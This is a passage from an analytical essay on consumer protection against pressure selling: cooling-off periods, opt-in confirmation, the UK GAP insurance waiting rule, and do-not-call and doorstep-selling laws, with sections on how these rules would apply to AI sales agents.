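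For the other survey, Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. The 100 who answered the question put cancellations within three days at 0.3% of their companies' contracts. The figure is rough because about a third of respondents did not know the number or left cancellations to their distributors. Still, it fits the consumer survey, since at that rate only one or two of the roughly 440 people who had bought at a product party would be expected to cancel.

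Companies' cancellation rates also varied widely around the executives' average. Some 47 executives reported at least one cancellation, and their average rate was 6%. Four put their company's rate at 20%, and one put it at 28%. A high rate might come from hard selling, from telling buyers clearly about their rights, or from both.

Sovern surveyed sellers again in 2010. His research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, and 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions. Most of the 200 were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms, because pure door-to-door sellers had become too rare to survey. Of the 200, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, and they had given out at least 162,546 notices in total. Thirty-five percent of the businesses said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more did.

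Sellers who mentioned the right aloud were more likely to report cancellations. Among the 51 who never mentioned it, 53% said that no buyer had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of the 106 who did. One of the 51 told the researchers that by mentioning the right, "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The FTC's rule requires sellers to mention the right, so any of the 51 whose sales it covered were breaking it.

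The difference is statistically significant, but sellers chose whether to speak, and those who did may also have been more willing to let a doubtful customer go. Sovern's other comparison is weaker because he counted vague answers such as "very few" as 1% to 5%, and all eleven of those answers came from sellers who spoke. On his count, 43% of the sellers who spoke had cancellation rates of at least 1%, compared with 20% of those who did not. If the eleven vague answers meant less than 1%, the 43% would fall to about 33%.

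Sellers who agree to answer a stranger's questions may also behave better than those who refuse. Sovern acknowledges this and notes that 14 of his respondents mentioned high-pressure selling by other businesses. We can learn little from his figures about the customers of the worst sellers.

*Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (Consumer Affairs Victoria, 2009) reports much heavier use of the right in a telephone survey of 1,500 residents of the Australian state. About four in ten had bought something with a cooling-off period in the previous two years, and 8% of all Victorians had used the right, or almost one in five of those to whom it applied. This is a share of people over two years, some of whom signed several contracts, so it is not directly comparable with the American shares of contracts. But that difference probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

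Buyers in Victoria had ten days to cancel a doorstep or telephone sale, but almost half of those who cancelled did so within three days, so the longer period explains only part of the difference. The type of product probably mattered too. Gas and electricity contracts made up 59% of the cancelled purchases, and a customer who cancels one has nothing to send back. The old supplier also has a reason to help the customer cancel. A customer whom the agency calls Mandy signed up with a door-to-door energy salesman, then phoned her existing supplier and cancelled the new contract when it beat the offer. Of those who cancelled, 53% said the deal was poor or of no benefit to them, 35% felt misled and only 12% mentioned pressure.

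### Why people keep what they regret

Many people who regret a purchase still do not cancel it. In Victoria, 24% of buyers had second thoughts, and the share was 37% among those who bought at the door and 49% among those who bought by telephone. Among dissatisfied buyers asked why they had not cancelled, 23% said the cancellation period had ended, 16% had not thought of it and 9% said it seemed too hard. Only 3% said it was because they did not know of the right, although a third of all buyers had been unaware of it when they bought.

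Some buyers come to regret a purchase too late for a short cancellation period to help them. A mother called Louise paid about $8,000 for an educational computer program after a salesman told her that her children were years behind their classmates. The children lost interest, but only after the ten-day cancellation period had ended. Louise said she would have felt uncomfortable sending the program back before giving it a proper try.

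Some buyers also don't cancel because they want to be polite. In the 1981 consumer survey, 27% of the dissatisfied buyers who gave reasons for doing nothing said they did not want to offend the salesperson. The same share thought that complaining would do no good.

Sovern adds several explanations from psychology. People value a thing more once they feel they own it (the endowment effect). In one experiment, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a candy bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap. The effect can start before delivery, since people in another study came to prefer a restaurant after receiving a coupon for it. People also tend to leave things as they are, justify past decisions, and overestimate how likely they are to follow through on a plan to cancel. But Sovern found that sellers who mentioned the right to cancel reported more cancellations than those who didn't,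 which suggests that a reminder helps some people overcome these tendencies.

The right may even bring in buyers who would otherwise have said no. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) argues that the right gives sellers a reason to secure commitments that outlast the cooling-off period. A surprised buyer agrees quickly, wants to return the seller's favours and, having agreed, wants to act consistently. Cancelling also takes time and effort, so doing nothing is easier. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign and too few will cancel. He notes that sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves, which makes people feel more committed to it.

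Hoeppner's argument is theoretical, but sellers have described parts of it. In Sovern's survey, 31% of respondents thought the right to cancel made buyers more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not. An introduction agent in Victoria, who sold dating services, said of the right, "It definitely helps them commit." Another agent said that about three clients a month changed their minds at first, but that only one in three cancelled after staff talked to them about their concerns.

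Other Victorian sellers had more cancellations. At a telecommunications company whose sales teams used the cooling-off period as a selling point, 20% of buyers cancelled. A company selling courses on getting rich said that when it once promoted a cooling-off period at a seminar, about 70% of buyers asked for their money back. These figures are individual companies' recollections, so they don't establish typical rates, but they do show that buyers can cancel in large numbers when they know about the right and bought in a rush.

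Hoeppner therefore proposes opt-in confirmation, under which a sale would be cancelled unless the buyer confirmed it. Donald Elberson of the Consumer Assembly of Greater New York had already asked the FTC for such a rule in 1971. He said that three days was too short, and wanted a doorstep sale to remain incomplete until the buyer sent in an approval.

### Did the rule deter pressure selling?

Few cancellations would be a good sign if they meant that sellers had stopped pressuring people. At the FTC's hearings, several witnesses said complaints had fallen sharply after their states passed cooling-off laws. The Maryland Consumers Association had received no complaints about home selling since its state's law took effect in July 1970. A professor in Massachusetts said an official there believed complaints had virtually stopped.

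The reports came mostly from people who supported the rule, and nobody compared those states with others over the same period. Other evidence suggested the opposite. Michigan's consumer council received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, despite the state's law, and in only seven of those cases had the buyer asked to cancel within three business days. A witness from a direct-selling company said that dishonest sellers could accept an occasional cancellation and carry on.

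Connecticut's dealers reported very few cancellations even in the law's early years. If the law had deterred bad sales practices, cancellations should have started high and then fallen. Most dealers had already allowed cancellations before the law, so it gave them little reason to change. In the Walker survey, 81% of the 53 executives who remembered how their company worked before the FTC's rule also said it had already let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days.

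Sovern doubts that an event as rare as a cancellation would deter an unscrupulous seller. Fred McChesney, who reviewed the FTC's evidence in 1984, had a different explanation, that the problem had never been widespread. Sovern finds the historical record too mixed to settle the matter. In the 1981 consumer survey, 76.6% of telephone buyers were very satisfied in states that gave them a right to cancel telephone purchases, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it than people in states with it, so the law can hardly explain the difference.

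The Victorian telecommunications company is the clearest case of deterrence. So many customers were cancelling that management decided using the cooling-off period to lure customers cost too much, and retrained the sales staff. Cancellations then fell from 20% to 5%. The right changed the company's behavior only because cancellations were frequent enough to cost it money. That seldom seems to have happened in the United States.

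One argument for keeping the rule is that it costs sellers little. Before the FTC adopted it, a lawyer for the direct-selling company Amway predicted that a similar bill would bring "a total destruction of our industry". In 1981, about half the executives in the Walker survey reported some expense, mainly for printing, staff and record-keeping. By 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right had cost them nothing or very little. The FTC reviewed the rule in 1995 and kept it. When the agency asked for comments again in 2009, it received only six. The main direct-selling trade association supported the rule, and the one seller who objected sold fresh fish, which is worth little by the time the seller can collect it from a buyer who has cancelled.

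A cheap but ineffective rule can still do harm if it takes the place of a better one. In *Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Help Consumer Protection Laws?*, Sovern (2014) argues that lawmakers rarely adopt several solutions to the same problem, so an ineffective protection can make an effective one look unnecessary. A seller can also use the right to cancel as a defence. When a borrower sued the mortgage lender First Alliance, the company told the press that the borrower had had two chances to cancel.

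### Europe's 14 days for online sales

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, adopted in 2011, goes further than the American rule. It gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a doorstep contract or a distance contract, which is one made without meeting the trader, for example by telephone or in a chat window. For services, the period starts when they make the contract. For goods, it starts when the goods arrive, so the buyer can inspect them before deciding, which the Yale authors had thought essential. If the trader fails to tell the buyer about the right, the period can last up to twelve months longer.

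The directive makes exceptions for purchases that a trader could not easily resell or take back, such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates. A buyer of digital content, such as a film, loses the right to cancel once the download or stream begins, if they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right. A buyer of services keeps the right until the trader has performed the service in full. A buyer who asks for the service to start straight away and later cancels pays for the part they have received. In Europe, the broadband customer could cancel her new contract on the tenth day and would owe about ten days' charges for the faster plan.

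The right is weaker for free trials. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Sofatutor, an online tutoring service that gave new subscribers 30 free days before charging them. An Austrian consumer association argued that subscribers should get another 14 days to cancel once the charges began. The court held that subscribers have the right only once, at sign-up, provided the trader made clear then that the subscription would start to cost money. If the trader did not, subscribers get a new cancellation period when the trial ends.

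A clearly informed Sofatutor customer therefore loses the right about two weeks before the first payment. The customer could still end the subscription at any time during the trial, so the ruling mainly hurts people who forget. Inertia also kept many doorstep buyers from cancelling. The UK's 2024 consumer law provides for a second cooling-off period when a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

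Since 19 June 2026, traders who make contracts through a website or app in the EU have also had to provide a withdrawal button. The button must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer enters a name, identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm. The trader must acknowledge the withdrawal and record when it arrived.

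The button lets a buyer cancel without facing the seller. In Victoria, 85% of those who cancelled had to talk to the company or the person who had sold them the product, and some dissatisfied buyers said they felt too intimidated to do it. A visible button may also remind people that they can cancel. The button does less for someone who is still pleased with a bad purchase when the 14 days run out.

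### What carries over to an AI seller

An AI sales agent's customer can close the window and compare prices in another tab, so two of the three original arguments for a cooling-off period are now much weaker. The argument about pressure still applies, but the remedy depended on the salesman going home, and an AI agent can keep talking to the buyer throughout the cooling-off period. The Victorian introduction agency talked two of every three wavering clients into staying, and an AI agent could talk to every buyer for a few cents per conversation. It could ask on the second day how the new plan was working and answer doubts before the buyer cancelled. Extra time also does little for buyers who do not know that the agent steered them, and even after Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, most readers kept their choice. The spoken notice is better suited to AI sales, because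 a trader can program an agent to mention the right to cancel in every sale, and the chat log will show whether it did. To restore the pause that doorstep buyers had, a rule would also have to stop the agent from contacting the buyer about the purchase during the cooling-off period unless the buyer wrote first. In the EU, such a rule could build on the existing 14-day right and withdrawal button, but the FTC would first have to extend its rule to online sales.

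## Does a pause before the contract work better?

A buyer who changes her mind during a cooling-off period has to cancel a contract. If the broadband customer does nothing after her chat, she has bought the faster plan. A deferred sale would delay her order, and an opt-in confirmation would let her agreement lapse unless she confirmed it. Under either, she would not buy the plan if she did nothing.

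A deferred sale usually lets the seller return after the delay and ask again, while under a strict opt-in rule only the buyer can take the next step. Many jurisdictions already make people wait before they marry, divorce or adopt, and *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes such laws as putting time between choosing and acting.

Reversing the default doesn't eliminate inertia, but it changes who is harmed by it. Suppose 100 people agree to a plan, 30 of them would turn it down on reflection, and half of each group never act. With a cooling-off period, 15 people keep a plan they don't want because they never cancel. With an opt-in, nobody does, but 35 people lose a plan they want because they never confirm. The opt-in leads to more mistakes, but each usually costs the customer less. Someone who forgot to confirm can order the plan next week, while someone stuck with an extra $15 a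 month for a year pays $180.

### Two days to think about GAP insurance

The best evidence on a pause comes from insurance sold by British car dealers. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers a loss that ordinary motor insurance does not. If a car bought for £20,000 is stolen when it is worth £14,000, the motor insurer pays £14,000 and a GAP policy can pay the other £6,000. Dealers sell most of these policies along with the car.

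In 2014 the FCA reported that customers got back only £10 in claims for every £100 they paid dealers for GAP cover. About 59% of buyers had not thought about the insurance before the day they bought it, and many did not know that other firms sold it for less. The FCA estimated that customers were overpaying by £76 million to £121 million a year.

Its rule took effect on 1 September 2015. A dealer must give the customer written information about the cover, including that other firms sell it, and may not complete the sale until two clear days have passed. A customer who wants the cover sooner can contact the dealer and finish the purchase a day after the dealer first raised it.

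*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) estimated the rule's effect by comparing sales of GAP with sales of wheel protection, an add-on policy for tyres and alloy wheels that the rule did not cover. Comparing GAP sales before and after the rule would not have isolated its effect, because car finance was growing quickly in those years and a buyer with a large loan has more reason to want GAP cover. Sales of the two products had followed similar trends before September 2015. The researchers assumed that this would have continued without the rule, and attributed the later difference to it. Their data came from 41 firms and included 4.3 million GAP policies but only 0.4 million wheel policies (FCA, *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/1*, 2018).

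| Outcome | What the FCA had expected | What the evaluation found |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers' GAP sales | 10% to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower than without the rule |
| Share of GAP policies that people bought separately from the car | 33% to 40% | 8% in the first year, up from 6% |
| Dealers' GAP prices | Unchanged, or about 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower than without the rule |
| Benefit to consumers | £31 million to £54 million a year | £26 million to £28 million a year |

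Dealers' actual sales fell much less than the estimate in the first row, from 1,012,000 in the year before the rule to 946,000 in the first year after it and 996,000 in the second. For the estimate to be right, dealers would have had to sell roughly 1.2 million policies a year without the rule. That is plausible given the growth in car finance, but the estimate depends on wheel protection being a fair comparison. If dealers who could no longer close a GAP sale on the spot pushed wheel protection instead, the estimate is too high.

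The effect is smaller on a cruder measure, the ratio of dealers' GAP sales to new vehicle registrations. That ratio was 36% in the year before the rule, 32% in the year after and 34% in the year after that. It fell by about 11% and then recovered nearly half of the loss.

The FCA had hoped customers would use the two days to find a cheaper policy. In its 2018 survey, 45% of people who bought from a dealer had shopped around, up from 17% in 2014. The share who said a convincing salesperson was a reason for their choice fell from 78% to 32%. The two surveys used different recruitment methods, so these comparisons are rough, but the changes are large.

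Yet few customers switched to separate sellers. Growth in separate sales could account for at most 8% to 13% of the sales dealers lost, so most of the lost customers apparently bought no GAP cover. Dealers also felt little pressure to cut prices. After inflation, their average price rose from £375 to £387 over two years, while the average price from separate sellers fell from £186 to £162. Brauner and colleagues estimate that dealers' prices would have risen slightly more without the rule, but advise caution about that result.

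Complying cost firms £5 million to £8 million at the start and about £1 million a year afterwards, well below the estimated benefit. But the size of that benefit depends on how many of the lost sales were bad ones. The researchers assumed that a fifth of dealers' sales before the rule had gone to people who did not need the cover. They compared the estimated 19% fall in sales with that fifth, and so treated almost every lost sale as unneeded. The product's record makes it likely that most were. Still, some customers must have wanted the cover, valued the convenience of buying it from the dealer, and never gone back to finish the purchase.

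The insurance remained poor value. In February 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to the FCA's request to suspend GAP sales. According to the FCA, only 6% of premiums were paid out in claims, and some firms were paying up to 70% of the premium in commission to sellers such as car dealers. The pause before the contract had given customers a better chance to refuse a bad policy, but it did little for those who still bought one, because it did not limit commissions and barely affected the price.

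### Was it the pause or the information?

The FCA introduced the written information and the two-day wait on the same date and for the same dealers. No group of customers got one without the other, so the sales data cannot show how much each contributed.

The 2018 survey asked people how useful they had found each part. Among those who bought from a dealer, 88% found the dealer's information useful and 76% found having time to think useful. Among those who bought elsewhere, 64% found the information useful and 83% found the time useful. These answers fit the idea that time mattered most to people who used it to look around, but people are not reliable judges of what changed their minds.

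An Australian experiment suggests that information alone could explain much of the fall. Since October 2021, Australian sellers have had to wait at least four days after the main purchase before selling most add-on insurance. They must also give the customer a short information statement, which lets the customer refuse any follow-up. Before the law took effect, *Slowing down to add it up* (Watkins, Breckenridge and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of the statement on 6,243 adults.

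Participants made an imaginary purchase of a phone, flights or a loan, then saw an advertisement for add-on insurance. Some went straight to the checkout. Others first saw the statement, which told them that the insurance was not compulsory and asked whether they needed it and could get a better deal elsewhere. At the checkout, 29% of those who had seen the statement took the insurance, compared with 38% of those who had not. The statement therefore reduced take-up by 24% without a waiting period, slightly more than the estimated effect of the whole GAP rule. The effect in the loan scenario was too small to distinguish from chance.

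Nobody in this experiment spent real money or faced a salesperson, so the effect in a showroom could be quite different. The statement also created a brief pause by interrupting the purchase for a few seconds. Even so, the result means we can't safely attribute the fall in GAP sales mainly to the two-day wait. Australian sales figures would have the same problem, because the law there also combines a wait with a statement.

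### Cooling-off against opt-in

Paul Harrison and Josh Newton, of Deakin University in Australia, compared the two defaults directly. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2016), a Melbourne legal service that commissioned the work, described the design in a submission to a government review. The researchers offered 759 people online a choice between $2 at once and $1 plus a chance to win $25. They then took 240 people who had chosen the gamble and randomly assigned 60 to each of four groups:

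- The control group simply received the gamble.
- The cooling-off group had 48 hours to switch to the $2.
- One opt-in group had to write in within 48 hours to confirm the gamble. Anyone who did not got the $2.
- The other opt-in group received an email within 48 hours asking them to confirm. Anyone who did not reply got the $2.

Nobody in the cooling-off group switched, and nobody confirmed the gamble without a prompt. Only the email produced a response, from about 30% of those who received it.

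The published accounts disagree about what that 30% did. Harrison writes in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that they responded only when the seller asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) says they changed to the alternative. Harrison's version fits the design better, since a person who wanted the $2 didn't need to reply.

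The results support the claim that people rarely act when little is at stake, so the default decides what they get. Consumer Action went further, concluding that cooling-off rights don't protect people and that an opt-in may work far better. All 60 people in the unprompted opt-in group had said they preferred the gamble, but all of them ended up with the $2. They had just rejected the $2 without pressure from a salesperson, although Harrison describes it as subjectively better. For this group, the opt-in blocked a wanted choice every time. People would presumably make more effort to keep a broadband plan than a lottery ticket, though the experiment can't show how much more.

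### What sellers do during the wait

A wait helps buyers only if they still see the decision as open, since someone who thinks the matter is settled is unlikely to spend two days reconsidering it. In the FCA's 2018 survey, 63% of people who had bought GAP cover from a dealer believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have broken the rule requiring a wait, while other customers may have agreed that day and left only the paperwork for later.

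UK crypto firms have found other ways to weaken a pause. Under rules that took effect in October 2023 and applied to every firm by January 2024, a first-time customer who asks for an offer to invest must wait at least 24 hours to see it. The FCA calls this a cooling-off period, but it works as a deferred sale because it comes before any purchase. When the wait ends, the firm must give the customer equally prominent options to continue or leave.

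All the firms reviewed in the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) had built in the 24-hour wait. But several gave customers no express choice at the end of it, or made one option more prominent than the other. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without first explaining what it would cost to withdraw it. A customer whose money is already in the account has a reason to go ahead. The FCA assessed whether firms complied, so its review doesn't show whether the wait prevents unwise purchases.

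Australian law blocks the deposit tactic for doorstep and telephone sales. Consumer Protection WA's *Cooling-off and cancelling unsolicited contracts* (2024) explains that a seller may not take payment, supply services or deliver goods priced over $500 during the ten-business-day cooling-off period. The contract still stands if the buyer does nothing, but a buyer who has neither paid nor received anything can cancel without having to recover money or return goods.

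Harrison would also stop the seller from contacting the buyer. Under his proposal, the buyer would have to call the company 24 to 48 hours after signing, or the contract would lapse. The GAP rule is looser, because a dealer can call the customer and complete the sale after two days. A ban on contact would protect people who find it hard to say no, but in Harrison's experiment nobody confirmed without a prompt. A single notice with fixed wording at the end of the wait might be a workable compromise, since it would remind the buyer without repeating the sales pitch.

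Sellers could also turn the pause into a selling point. Gerard Brody, then chief executive of Consumer Action Law Centre, complained in the centre's *Cooling off doesn't work* that salespeople use the right to cancel as "false reassurance" that an agreement won't be binding. With an opt-in, a salesperson could truthfully offer much the same reassurance.

### What buyers and sellers lose

The main objection to an opt-in is that people who want a product may forget to confirm it, so the opt-in may be "too effective", as WEstjustice's *Knock it off!* (2017) puts it. WEstjustice, another Australian legal centre, replies that opponents of cooling-off periods also predicted disaster, and it proposes a trial on doorstep sales of solar panels. A trial makes sense, but the comparison with cooling-off periods is weak. Those periods cost sellers little because so few doorstep buyers cancelled, whereas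 under an opt-in sellers would lose every customer who did nothing.

Australia has had a related rule for vocational students since January 2016, after mis-selling wasted billions of dollars of public money. A college may not accept a student's loan application until two business days after enrolment. A student who changes their mind in that time has not yet taken on the debt, and one who still wants the course waits two days.

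A delay can do more harm when the buyer needs the product at once, so the delay in the GAP rule would be hard to justify for a locksmith or a replacement boiler. Before the rule, the FCA estimated that customers might suffer £90,000 to £490,000 in uninsured losses while they waited. That is small compared with the expected benefit, and the customers who care most can finish the purchase a day early.

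For cheap goods, the inconvenience of a pause can outweigh the protection. The GAP rule cost about £1.40 to run for each policy that dealers sold, which is trivial for a policy costing around £380. The same amount would be a heavy charge on an eBook, and the buyer would also have the annoyance of coming back two days later.

Sellers also argue that a pause weakens competition. Anne Whitehouse, who ran an Australian body for face-to-face sales companies, told The New Daily in *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016) that doorstep and telephone selling drives prices down, and that a second confirmation would create another barrier for consumers. She said that only about four in 10,000 doorstep sales led to a complaint. That figure is a weak measure of regret, because many people who regret a purchase never complain. Her argument about competition is stronger when a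 salesperson tells people about a better deal than the one they have. The GAP evaluation offers it some support, since firms that sold the cover separately said they relied partly on dealers to make customers aware of it.

### What carries over to an AI seller

A pause suits sales in which the seller raises the product and the buyer will be tied to it for months. The broadband customer, for example, came for a repair and left with a twelve-month contract, much as many car buyers left with insurance they had not thought about beforehand. A pause would only annoy someone who asks an agent to find a returnable lamp. If the broadband customer needs the faster plan urgently, the company could start it at once, charge by the month, and delay only the twelve-month term until she confirms it. An AI agent can apply the delay automatically and record it. As with a cooling-off period, the trader should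 not contact the customer about the purchase during the wait, except to send one notice in fixed wording at the end. If the customer writes first, the agent could answer the question without adding a new offer. The customer should also learn at the start that the company told the agent to recommend the plan, so that she has a reason to check its advice. The travel customer asked to cancel, so his membership would have to end unless he later confirmed that he wanted the half-price deal.

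## Can the law stop the seller from starting the conversation?

Cooling-off periods and deferred sales allow the pitch but give the buyer time afterwards. Other laws are meant to prevent the seller from making contact at all. They help people who find it hard to say no, because those people don't have to refuse a pitch. But they also block pitches that some customers would have welcomed, so most of them let customers invite contact.

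These laws differ mainly in who has to act. An opt-out rule lets sellers approach anyone who has not objected, while an opt-in rule lets them approach only people who have agreed beforehand.

### Uninvited sellers at the door

In 1931, Green River, Wyoming, adopted an opt-in rule for doorstep selling, making it an offence to call at a home to sell something unless the resident had invited the seller. More than 400 American communities followed, according to Time's *The Press Slamming the Door*, at a time when house-to-house sellers were taking about $1.4 billion a year.

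One of those communities was Alexandria, Louisiana, where some householders had complained about rude salesmen and others objected to any uninvited visit. Jack Breard, a regional representative for a company that sold magazine subscriptions, deliberately got himself arrested to test the ordinance, and faced a $25 fine or 30 days in jail. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that free speech does not require a community to admit magazine sellers to people's homes. Breard could make a free-speech argument only because he sold magazines, and the Court added that sellers of "gadgets or brushes" could not make it.

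Half a century later, the Court set a limit in *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The village of Stratton, Ohio, required a permit from anyone who wanted to go door to door to promote a cause, and a group of Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the ordinance. The Court accepted that the village could try to prevent fraud and protect privacy, but ruled that the ordinance covered too much speech. The Court also found no evidence of a special crime problem linked to doorstep visits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Ohio Town's Door-to-Door Ordinance Unconstitutional* notes that the majority thought the ordinance might have survived if it had covered only commercial activity and fundraising.

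An American town can therefore restrict selling more easily than preaching, but it must still justify the restriction. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a 7 p.m. curfew on commercial doorstep selling in Castle Rock, Colorado, because the town had not shown that the curfew would make residents safer or protect their privacy. This lack of evidence is typical, as nobody appears to have measured whether Green River ordinances reduced complaints, bad purchases or sales.

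### Australia's conduct rules and Denmark's ban

Australia allows uninvited doorstep selling but regulates the visit. Under its national consumer law, a seller without an appointment may not call on Sundays or public holidays, before 9 a.m., or after 6 p.m. (5 p.m. on Saturdays). Before starting to negotiate, the seller must say who they are, that they have come to sell something, and that they must leave if the resident asks. If asked, the seller must leave at once and may not return for the same supplier for at least 30 days. The Federal Court has treated a "Do Not Knock" sign as a request to leave. If a seller breaks these rules, they risk a penalty, and the buyer has three months to cancel instead of ten business days.

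The duty to leave would have helped Christian White when a magazine salesman ignored two refusals. But the resident still has to open the door and tell a stranger to go, which is hard for a polite or frightened person. The Victorian survey predates the national law, so it can't show whether these duties reduced regret among doorstep buyers.

In 2013 Australia's three largest energy retailers stopped uninvited doorstep selling after court cases over their sales agents' conduct and much bad publicity. Their decision fits the deterrence argument, but the cost of a sales method that angered customers and led to frequent cancellations may have mattered as much.

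Denmark has gone further since the late 1970s by banning traders from approaching consumers at home, at work or by telephone to make a sale unless the consumer has asked for the contact. The law exempts telephone sales of a few products, including newspaper subscriptions and insurance. A contract made in breach of the ban does not bind the consumer, who therefore doesn't have to cancel it by a deadline, as they would under a cooling-off right. As with the Green River ordinances, there seem to be no good figures comparing complaints and spending before and after the ban.

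### The US Do Not Call Registry

Telephone selling is easier to study because people can count calls. The US opened its National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. Anyone can add a number for free, and telemarketers must remove newly registered numbers from their lists at least every 31 days. Charities, political campaigns and pollsters are exempt, as are companies that have an established business relationship with the person or written permission to call. By September 2025 the registry held 258.5 million numbers, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

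The registry seems to have worked well at first. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cites a survey, taken less than a year after the registry opened, in which people who had signed up recalled their telemarketing calls falling from 30 a month to six. Recall errors are unlikely to explain a drop of four fifths, though those who registered had been getting unusually many calls.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Complaints fell from 5.0 million in fiscal year 2021 to about 2.1 million in 2023 and 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in 2025. The FTC described this as a drop of about 48% in unwanted calls since 2021, but the figures count unverified complaints, not calls. The call-blocking company YouMail, which estimates calls directly, put automated calls, or robocalls, at about 50 billion in 2021, or 4.2 billion a month. Its estimate for April 2026 is also 4.2 billion, about 13 per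 person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). That count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls may have fallen even though the total did not. People may also have stopped bothering to complain.

Complaints about robocalls fell by 53% between 2021 and 2025, and complaints about live callers fell by 27%. Robocalls still accounted for three fifths of the complaints in 2025. Most automated sales calls are illegal without written consent, whether or not the number is on the registry, so these callers are generally breaking a stricter rule than the registry's.

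The registry works only if sellers check it. Between about 9,400 and 12,100 organisations did so each year from 2021 to 2025. A fraudster selling fake debt relief won't be among them, and calls about reducing debt drew more complaints in 2025 than calls on any other topic.

Enforcement rarely reaches such callers, who can dial cheaply over the internet, display a false number and work from abroad. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and shares responsibility for these calls with the FTC, can impose fines but must ask the Department of Justice to collect them in court. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither body collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In 2024 it won a $10 million penalty against a company that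 had facilitated billions of illegal calls, but the company couldn't pay.

The FCC has therefore put more of the burden on telephone companies, which must check who their customers are, verify caller identity on internet-based networks and block some suspicious traffic. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. When regulators close one route, the number of robocalls often falls and then recovers as callers find another.

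### France's switch to prior consent

France also began with an opt-out list, called Bloctel. A report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that few people used the list and that it did not protect those who did. On 11 August 2026, France replaced the list with an opt-in rule.

Service-Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026), the government's guide to the new rule, explains that a company may make a sales call only with the consumer's prior consent or to offer something related to a contract the consumer already has. Newspaper and magazine subscriptions are exempt. To get consent, the company must say what kind of product it wants to call about and for how long. Consent can't last more than a year or renew automatically, and the consumer can withdraw it orally. In a dispute, the company must prove it had consent. A contract that results from an illegal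 call is invalid.

The early results are disappointing. The official complaints website received 16,000 reports in the first month, twice the earlier average (Chekiri, *16 000 signalements en un mois*, 2026). The total had reached 43,000 by the end of September (Yaktu, *Démarchage téléphonique*, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, people were reporting calls faster in September than in August.

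France's consumer protection authority warns that more reports need not mean more calls. News coverage told millions of people that unsolicited sales calls had become illegal and where to report them. But a sharp fall in calls would probably have shown up in other evidence. 24matins' *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026) reports that the magazine *60 Millions de consommateurs* found calls dipped for only about ten days before returning to their usual rate. Chekiri quotes a 28-year-old from Rouen who logged no calls in his spreadsheet from 11 to 15 August, then 49 in less than three weeks.

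A few months is too short a time to judge the law, especially since investigations take time. Small fines could still weaken it. *Démarchage téléphonique* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a home-renovation company in Haute-Garonne paid €75 for each of 3,377 calls, or about €253,000 in total, in a sector where France had already banned telephone selling. The legal maximum for a company is €375,000 for a single call, according to *France is banning unsolicited telemarketing calls starting next week* (Corbet, 2026). French authorities can act against a company abroad if they can identify it. In 2025, they fined an Ireland-based company €6 million for calling people on the old list.

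A more basic weakness of the opt-in rule is that companies can collect consent in bulk. Parliament delayed the law partly to help them do it. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, businesses needed more than a year so that they could ask customers for permission to call during a full season of ordinary dealings. A customer who ticks a consent box while buying a sofa may not remember it by the time the company calls.

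### When an AI makes the call

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law that restricts calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. A company must therefore get a person's written consent before using an AI voice to make them a sales call. According to JD Supra, an AI that listens and replies is not exempt, because the test is whether a real person is speaking in real time. LexBlog reports that the call is still covered if an employee is on the line controlling the voice.

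The ruling restricts AI sellers more than human ones. The broadband company's business relationship with an existing customer would let an employee phone her about a faster plan even if her number is on the registry. If an AI voice made the same call, the company would need her written consent. Since an AI agent can make a million such calls for little money, there is a case for treating it more strictly.

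However, the ruling doesn't ban AI voices or require consent to use AI to write text, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could in principle decide that AI voices aren't "artificial" under that law, although the word naturally describes a voice that a computer generates.

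### Sellers' objections

Sellers have argued since Breard's time that these rules restrict speech. The most successful defense in court has been that the listener chooses whether to be contacted. A federal appeals court upheld the Do Not Call Registry in 2004, largely because it blocks only commercial calls to people who have asked not to receive them. An opt-in rule is harder to defend this way because it also blocks sellers the consumer has never considered. *Breard* supports such a rule for door-to-door sales, but the Supreme Court decided that case before it gave advertising much constitutional protection.

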